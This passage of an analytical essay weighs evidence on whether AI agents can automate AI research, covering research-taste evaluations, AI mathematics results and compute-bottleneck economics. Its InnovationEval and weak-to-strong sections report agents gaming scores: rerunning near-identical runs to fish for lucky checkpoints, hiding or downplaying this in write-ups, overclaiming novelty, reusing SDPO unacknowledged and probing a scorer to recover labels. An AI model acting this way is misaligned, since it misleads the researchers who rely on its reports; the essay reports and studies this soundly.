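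Two papers are too few to say how often agents fail like this. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they acknowledge as a possible bias. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news story, reports that some experts blamed the software around the model and thought tighter controls would have fixed part of the problem. This is plausible for failures such as exceeding the page limit and losing track of the deadline, but less convincing as an explanation for concluding from six failed attempts that something is impossible.

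The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex framework. This agent found a better dataset, but it also made no novel contribution, and it spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days. The team planned more runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which by Jaffe and Sherburn's measure is much better than Opus 4.8 at choosing experiments, so the scores of 2 and 1 describe what agents could do in mid-2026.

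### Rediscovering a method from a paper

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives the agent a score to improve, but a large improvement should require a new idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could match a real advance they had never seen. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had to develop a new technique for the later stages of training to beat a strong existing baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared each agent's improvement with the one reported in the SDPO paper.

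On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the techniques after similar training times, and counted only the part of Sol's method within the task's scope, the figure was 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique achieved nothing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* mentions that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which makes its failure harder to interpret.

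Both models nevertheless reported better results than their methods deserved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck, and the transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) and mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also described their mechanisms at length as if they were new, although the mechanisms did little and drew on existing work. OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5.6 reports cases of the model "fabricating research results", according to R&D World.

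GPT-5.6 Sol behaved better in the shadow evaluation, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding honestly. It may have behaved better because it had no score to inflate. If so, labs face a trade-off, because the scores that make it easy to train models to do research also give the models something to cheat on. Someone then has to check every claim and use research judgement to decide which results to trust.

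Owen and Bye also report three runs in which the models had some knowledge of the answer. While Epoch AI was finishing its work, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Another, Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the paper's result.

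If a lack of ideas were the only problem, these models should have done as well as the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is also still a bottleneck. This is evidence against the premise that AI systems can already do almost all research engineering, and against the view of some critics that only the ideas are missing.

But "execution" covers more than engineering here. Fable 5.1 had the right idea, but when its first experiments went badly, it had to decide whether SDPO didn't work or its own version had a bug or a bad setting. A published paper had reported large gains, so a bug or bad setting was much more likely, yet Fable 5.1 gave up. A supervisor would probably call this poor judgement, although it came up during what looks like an engineering task. If much of research consists of small decisions like this one, people can't neatly hand the engineering to machines and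 keep the judgement for themselves.

One method is limited evidence for any of these conclusions. Human researchers also often struggle to get someone else's technique working, and papers leave out important details, so some of the shortfall may have little to do with AI.

### How far the models' judgement goes

AI systems do best when somebody else has fixed both the goal and the measure of success. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code for training a small AI system run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how slow the starting code is, so nobody should read them as a speed-up of real training. The test requires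 little judgement, because a bad idea wastes only the time it takes to run the code.

TasteVal penalises bad ideas more heavily. The model under test chooses which experiments to run and interprets the results, but a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, implements the experiments. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each run has 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding agent under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

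Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is roughly like reaching a score in 17 hours that takes the expert 40 hours. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

This is the best evidence against the objection, at least for the part of judgement that consists of choosing experiments on a given problem. Two further results suggest that this part isn't sharply separate from a model's other abilities. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4, although the uncertainty is wide enough to include no gain. The model also began to write down predictions and set conditions for stopping a failing experiment.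 When they let Opus 4.8 do its own coding, its multiplier on these tasks barely changed, although McGrew thinks human researchers get ideas from working closely with the code.

In the same study, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and hasn't accelerated. Models are also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result means anything. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Earlier, in InnovationEval, Fable 5 had repeated its runs, but only to benefit from the chance variation.

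Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most used a known recipe or combined known parts, some changed a part, and none contained a newly invented part. A search through about 1,600 further experiments found no inventions either. But the human experts also invented nothing, and only 8% of their submissions changed a part. Tasks this short probably don't require invention, so they can't show whether a model can invent.

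Wen and colleagues gave agents a harder problem with a clear measure of success. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can provide the answers. It stands in for the problem people will face in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The measure is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (method's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

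The "best possible score" is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean scoring 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean scoring 79.4%. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

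The comparison somewhat favours the agents. The two researchers were tuning old methods, while the agents could combine methods, invent new ones and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. Some agents exploited the unlimited scoring by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest, or by changing one answer at a time to work out the correct labels. But the best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop it, so cheating doesn't explain all the results.

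Wen and colleagues applied another of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the gain was only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with. A large part of an experienced researcher's job is choosing experiments whose results will still hold in larger systems.

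The agents also depended on people for direction. The researchers assigned each one a different line of research to start from. Without these assignments, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches and recovered less of the gap. Wen and colleagues conclude that research may need diversity more than taste, though people supplied the diversity in this experiment. Their conclusion could be true when a training run takes under two hours, as theirs did, but at larger scales a lab can't try everything.

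Anthropic has also tested judgement in the middle of real projects. It took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, released five months later, 64% of the time.

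However, Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the time when researchers were going wrong and 20% when they weren't, it would match them overall only if they were going wrong at about two-thirds of such moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of improvement, but the 64% figure doesn't suggest that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

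Kanke gave models more freedom by letting them choose the question. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, each read seven new papers on language processing. For each paper they proposed five small experiments, predicted the results and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they seemed. Other agents then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way.

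The models were much less impressive at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. This fits what the two researchers told Field and colleagues, that the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones. But the auditors were also AI models, so the study partly measures whether models agree with each other about what is valuable.

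If taste is largely the ability to predict results, as Aschenbrenner suggests, models are improving at it only gradually. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their earlier runs. The best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

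### Originality in mathematics

By late 2026, AI systems were clearly capable of original ideas. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month, in *The Mathocalypse*, that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Aaronson had already described ten other open problems that an internal OpenAI model had solved, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. For one of them, the model constructed non-sofic groups, a kind of infinite group that mathematicians had never managed to find.

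In another case, AI found an object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Quanta Magazine suggests that the paper was one reason mathematicians had failed to find it. Hoffmann and colleagues did something similar when they questioned an accepted scaling law. Results like these answer much of Clark's worry in May that AI systems had shown little creativity.

The October results don't show that AI systems can choose what to work on. Mathematicians had posed the Unique Games Conjecture and agreed on its importance long before any model attempted it. Before those results, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's Astra model wasn't "posing interesting new conjectures" or building new branches of mathematics, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge. He added that it had tried other major problems without success. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Bernhard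 Riemann proposed it in 1859.

How much of this originality carries over to AI research depends partly on how easily ideas can be checked. A proof checker can conclusively verify a proof. A new network design has no proof, but a lab can train it and measure the loss. The transformer's inventors could test it within days, which made it more like a mathematical construction than a philosophical insight. AI systems that are good at inventing constructions may therefore also be good at inventing architectures.

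But a training run costs far more than checking a proof, and a good result in a small model may not hold in a large one, so a lab can't make millions of failed attempts the way a model can with a proof. The problem is also less well defined. An attempt to prove a conjecture has a clear end point, but a system asked to find a replacement for the transformer has to decide what the replacement should be better at. Other parts of AI research are even harder to check, such as whether a safety test measures what its designers intend. Even in mathematics, a proof can be shown to be correct before anyone understands it. The mathematician Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that formal checking had made people confident in the new object, but that the effort to digest the proof had "just begun".

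### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani described a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also led the shadow evaluation, so the essay is not independent of the experiment. Still, the contrast between the mathematics and the two rejected papers is striking, even though the mathematics came from newer models.

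In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan what would follow if models trained mostly on games, code and other simulated work became good at applying their skills where data is hard to collect. He agreed that this was exactly the kind of thing to watch for as a reason to change his mind.

TasteVal provides a small test. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring system, so that the models had to work out for themselves whether they were making progress. They compared Opus 4.5 with the newer Opus 5.0:

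| Model | Multiplier with a score | Multiplier without a score | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |

Without a score, both models lost about half of their efficiency or slightly more. The absolute gap grew from about 0.08 to 0.58, but the newer model kept at least as large a share of its efficiency as the older one did, and it was about nine times as efficient when both worked without a score. On this evidence, models are improving at roughly the same rate on both kinds of task, but they are further behind on the messy kind. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and in all of them a person had already chosen the problem.

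There is similar evidence from broader office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used the standards they apply to people to grade models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In a smaller attempt the previous February, AI had failed every task. The two sets of tasks were different, but AI is clearly improving at open-ended work.

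AI agents' ability to choose research problems remains largely untested, and labs don't appear to have handed that choice over to them. Kanke cites a METR assessment of AI agents at four frontier labs, which found no evidence that any of the labs relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. The labs could be acting out of caution, since letting an agent allocate compute is far riskier than letting it debug a training run.

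## The objection that compute, not labour, would limit automated research

Even if AI systems had excellent research judgement as well as engineering skill, they would still need chips to run experiments and find out which of their ideas work. A lab whose chips are always in use can't run more experiments just because it has more researchers. This objection is awkward for the scaling-centred view because it rests on the same belief, that progress depends on compute. The more progress depends on compute, the less a lab gains from an unlimited supply of automated engineers.

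The case for automation assumes that companies will keep supplying the compute. Most of the five lab researchers whom Forethought interviewed, however, expected waiting for experiments to hold back even a fully automated lab. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so extra labour would not speed up research enormously.

### How well labour can replace compute

Economists use production functions to describe how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A standard one, applied to AI research, is:

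Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

Y is the pace of research progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today, and the two inputs have equal weight. The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one eventually makes more of the other useless. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and a lab can make up for scarce compute with more labour.

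If a lab gets ten times the labour but no more chips, its speedup depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. Infinite labour would remove the second term and leave 1/0.5, so extra labour could never more than double the pace. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and progress is 3.2 times as fast. At an elasticity of 2, progress is 4.3 times as fast, and there is no limit to how much more labour could raise the pace.

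| r | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 240 | none |

The choice of elasticity matters fairly little for the first tenfold increase in labour, but enormously for the 900-fold increase that Forethought asked its interviewees to imagine. Forethought summarised their guesses as between 2 and 20 times, below the 30 times that an elasticity of 1 would give. On this formula, even the most optimistic guess implies that labour and compute are complements.

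That inference depends on the equal weights, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour had a weight of one third and the elasticity were 1, ten times the labour would produce only 2.2 times the progress, and 900 times the labour would produce about 10 times.

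Amdahl's law gives a similar ceiling, but it treats waiting for experiments as a fixed share of the work. In the production function, a lab can change its methods when labour becomes plentiful, for example by planning each experiment more carefully.

The elasticity matters most for forecasts of runaway progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI could speed up its own development without new hardware. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software further. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so progress accelerates only if research output grows faster than the difficulty of the next step.

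If a lab with ten times its original labour doubles that labour, research output rises by 73% at an elasticity of 2, by 41% at 1 and by only 5% at 0.5. At 0.5, the next doubling of software efficiency would arrive sooner than the previous one only if it took less than 5% more work. Eth and Davidson assumed an elasticity of 1.

### What the labs' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what labs bought. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so labs should have bought much more compute per employee if they can easily use it in place of labour, and only slightly more if they need the two in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and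 DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their simpler model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labs can replace one input with the other very easily. Their second model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. These experiments are roughly the size of a lab's biggest training runs, so when those runs become ten times larger, the lab needs ten times the research compute to do the same number of experiments. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without more experiments.

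Both results come from the fact that labs spent a shrinking share of their research money on wages. The simpler model uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell, so labs appear to have moved towards the input that was getting cheaper. The second model uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs were growing so quickly. In that model, labs were spending a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, as if they couldn't do without it.

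Whitfill and Wu find a runaway plausible if the elasticity is above 1, provided ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, a runaway would require ideas to become so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could start one by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data can't show which model is right. Outsiders don't know how much compute each lab used for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a news report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every lab in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second model is meant to measure how labs respond when such experiments become scarce. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". The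 model explains 98% of the variation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same training figures appear on both sides of the equation.

The simpler model has problems too. If it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the result, but the elasticity dropped to about zero. Whitfill and Wu say all their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the simpler model's elasticity was 0.89. A value below 1 counts against their conclusion, although the margin of error includes 1. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses from job adverts and salary websites.

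More years of the same data probably wouldn't help much, since the labs were scaling up everything at once. A lab could learn far more by giving some teams extra chips and others extra staff. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials of some kind.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. It estimated that only about $500 million of this, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, and attributed the rest to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. The estimate is based on press reports of OpenAI's total spending and Epoch AI's calculations of what each released model cost to train. Epoch AI counted the trial runs that prepare for a final run as research.

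On this estimate, research took nine times as much compute as final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it took a third as much. Much of the gap may come from what each source counts as training. If Whitfill and Wu's ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would cancel out of their elasticities, but it wouldn't if the true ratio changed over the decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar splits at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, so OpenAI doesn't seem unusual.

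The split is good evidence that AI research uses a great deal of compute. A lab wouldn't spend nine dollars on exploration for every dollar of final training if its staff could find the answers without running experiments. But it also means that researchers who wasted less of those nine dollars would free a large amount of compute, and most replies to the objection start from this point.

### Getting more from the same chips

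Tom Davidson collected the replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He was answering Epoch AI, which had pointed out that labour and capital in US manufacturing have an elasticity of about 0.7. By the formula above, an elasticity of 0.7 would cap AI progress at about six times its present pace. Other estimates from the wider economy imply caps ranging from about 2 to 100 times the present pace.

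Davidson gives these figures little weight. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a runaway would multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. AI researchers can also test an idea on a smaller model, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

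He also points out that research needs compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software then raises K in the formula as well as L, so the ceiling on output is no longer fixed. Doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever the elasticity.

Automated researchers could also save compute more directly. Forethought's interviewees suggested stopping hopeless experiments early, watching every run continuously and avoiding subtle mistakes, including running experiments that address the wrong question. Small experiments are limited more by coding time than by chips, so automating the coding would allow many more of them. Some work needs little compute, such as finding better prompts, building the software around a model or fine-tuning it for a specialised task. One interviewee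 would assign most of the AI workforce to writing training data for the next model. Davidson ranks routes like these at or near the top of his reasons for doubting the objection, because only one of them has to work.

Choosing better experiments also helps, and the TasteVal experiments now provide some direct evidence of this. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as a human expert to reach the same score, at least on problems small enough for one chip. If a lab could make the same saving across all its research, K would in effect double. With an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times the labour, the pace would rise from 1.8 to 3.3 times today's.

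Savings like these may be large, but many can happen only once. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code already reaches 50% of the hardware's possible speed, even a perfect programmer can only make it twice as fast. They expect AI to produce "growth spurts" when it speeds up some parts of model training and not others, because the parts it can't improve eventually make up most of the cost. Lambert expects AI to become superhuman at code optimisation sooner than at other kinds of engineering, so the first savings from automated engineering could come quickly and then run out. One of Forethought's interviewees thought labs already used their graphics chips very efficiently, particularly in large experiments, which would leave less to save.

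Davidson also estimates r from how much unlimited labour could speed up progress. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with it, he finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed progress up by less than 10 times, and he has some doubts about any ceiling below 30 times. He therefore puts r between −0.2 and 0. But four of the five people Forethought interviewed thought 900 times the labour would speed progress up by 10 times or less. They were imagining fast copies of ordinary colleagues, so their answers don't strictly conflict with his view, but they give little support for so high a ceiling.

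He says the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, the results for the two values already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown 900-fold.

### Whether experiments must be near full size

Sceptics have a good argument that better algorithms may not allow more useful experiments. Labs want to improve their next large model, and a test on a small one may not reveal what will help. If only experiments near full size are informative, the lab can run no more of them than before, because it also uses the efficiency gains to train a more capable model, and each informative experiment still takes roughly the same share of its chips. For example, one of Forethought's interviewees thought that training on human feedback, which works well on GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-2 at all.

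Davidson replies that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, since the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is probably the strongest argument on his side, but it would be much weaker if a large part of the apparent algorithmic progress came from the growth of the training runs.

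His other reply is that researchers can extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a lab's compute. Whitfill and Wu's second model allows for extrapolation from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a lab can run a thousand times as many of them. But as long as that fraction stays the same, the model's conclusions don't change, because the tests grow along with the frontier model. To get past the compute limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using ever smaller models to predict how large ones will perform. That requires judgement about which results will hold at scale, which is a different skill from running the tests quickly.

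Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software improvements alone can't drive runaway progress if experiments need to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that nobody knows whether they do.

Large experiments also take time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that capabilities can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every cycle includes a training run that takes weeks, the cycle time can't shrink that far, although growth could still be faster than exponential.

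Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year despite the bottleneck. That is high enough to take very seriously, but even Davidson, one of the idea's best-known defenders, thinks it is more likely not to happen.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

By September 2026, the debate could draw on measurements as well as models. That month Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is usually very optimistic about technology, published a sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology.

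*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) sums up Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in ability should speed research up by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, agree that each unit of progress has become more expensive, but they find that progress has accelerated.

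In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will help as much as many people expect. If so, L in the production function would be smaller than the number of agents suggests. A thousand agents may test overlapping ideas, as the nine agents in the weak-to-strong experiment did until people gave them separate directions.

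Naam links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues for his chart of the loop's strength, but their own calculation puts the loop much closer to the threshold. In their model, progress would keep accelerating even if a lab added no more people or chips, provided the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort grows, how much AI ability adds to research effort, and how much efficient algorithms add to AI ability.

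The Epoch Capabilities Index measures the ability of AI models on a common scale. Self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The gain since the launch of coding agents is estimated at about 9% per point, based on what AI engineers report about their own productivity. If that rate held, ten points would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with the required 4 times.

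So the loop is about 60% as strong as it would need to be, whereas Naam's figures imply 10 to 20%. Both estimates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues call theirs a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation, and engineers' reports of their own productivity are weak evidence. Labs have published no data on how much compute they use to run AI researchers, and little on how algorithmic efficiency has changed since 2024.

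The best reply to Naam is that the strength of the loop can change. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been rising lately and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Naam's claim that progress wasn't accelerating also soon became outdated. METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had sped up, mostly because of AI and not because training compute was growing faster. This doesn't refute his main claim, since progress can accelerate and still depend on a constant supply of new chips. But the fact that AI hasn't reached a threshold yet is poor evidence that it won't, and Naam accepts that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

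Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, offers a different reply, based on how researchers find ideas. Labs care whether a new method works, not whether anyone understands it, so he expects AI systems to do well by persistently combining ideas from neighbouring fields. He reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If Douglas is right, a shortage of chips didn't cause the delay, and more researchers might have shortened it. However, the example relies on hindsight, and a lab in 2015 would have had to test many other plausible designs that led nowhere.

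### What remains of the scaling-centred view

If compute explains nearly all AI progress, as the extreme version of the scaling-centred view holds, then automated engineers can't speed it up dramatically. The more moderate version holds that compute and engineering both matter, partly because good engineering gets more out of each chip. This version does support a substantial speed-up at first, because even in the pessimistic row of the table, ten times the labour nearly doubles the pace.

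Compute is also growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If compute and labour are complements, automation speeds up progress much more at a company that keeps buying chips. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, tripling compute alone makes progress 1.5 times as fast and multiplying labour by ten alone makes it 1.8 times as fast, but doing both makes it 4.6 times as fast.

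Running the AI researchers needn't use much of this compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid automation, projects that the leading company will use 5–10% of its compute to run them and 35% for their experiments.

Companies can also earn money from better AI and spend it on more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues model as a second, slower feedback loop. An argument for steady acceleration based on this loop depends on investors, chip factories and power stations as much as on automated engineers. And if useful experiments have to be near full size, a lab that triples both its compute and the size of its training runs can run no more experiments than before.

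## How much of past progress came from better algorithms

Both sides of the argument about compute rely on estimates of how fast algorithms have improved. Davidson uses them to argue that progress didn't slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, and forecasts of runaway progress start from the same estimates. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, because a new model usually has both better methods and more compute than the last one. Instead, they fix a level of performance and estimate how much less compute a later method needs to reach it.

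### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI applied this approach to AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the ImageNet test pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later networks from open-source code and recorded how much compute each used to reach that accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law made the same training about 11 times cheaper over the period.

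The most efficient network, EfficientNet, made 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and used half as much compute per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier improvement, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass used about 2.6 times as much compute, so it reduced total compute only about fourfold.

The 44-fold figure depends on some fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its creators had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. The rate also varies between tasks. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in compute over three years.

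### The standard estimate for language models

Retraining AlexNet takes little compute, but retraining large language models takes a lot, so Ho and colleagues used published results for their 2024 study, which became the standard estimate. They gathered over 400 language models tested on three collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank. For 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data. In the main analysis they kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

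They then fitted a scaling law in which better methods stretch both the parameters and the data as time passes:

L = E + A/(N × e^(nt))^a + B/(D × e^(dt))^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, n is the rate at which effective model size grows through better methods alone, and d is the corresponding rate for effective data. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. For example, if effective model size and effective data each doubled every 17 months, effective compute would double every 8.5 months.

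Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula. They tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others. The version they preferred omits E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data, and accounts for about 91% of the variation in the left-out results.

It implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 estimate of roughly two to six times a year. Compounded over ten years, the slow end of the confidence interval gives a 340-fold saving and the fast end a 100-million-fold saving.

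Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more compute-efficient from 2014 to 2023. No comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, so the figure is an extrapolation.

The method also treats algorithmic progress as a residual, the part of the improvement that growth in model size and data doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to extra labour or capital. Because companies adopted new methods and bigger budgets at the same time, the formula can easily attribute the gains from one to the other.

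Anson Ho, the first-named author, discusses a worse problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The formula assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, who also co-wrote the study of labs' spending, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Updated data have also widened the confidence interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

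### The same decade, described two ways

Suppose that over a decade training compute grew by seven orders of magnitude (ten-million-fold) and algorithmic efficiency by four (ten-thousand-fold). The two multiply, so effective compute grew by eleven orders of magnitude:

10^7 × 10^4 = 10^11

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied 4/11 of the growth, or about 36%, and compute supplied the other 64%.

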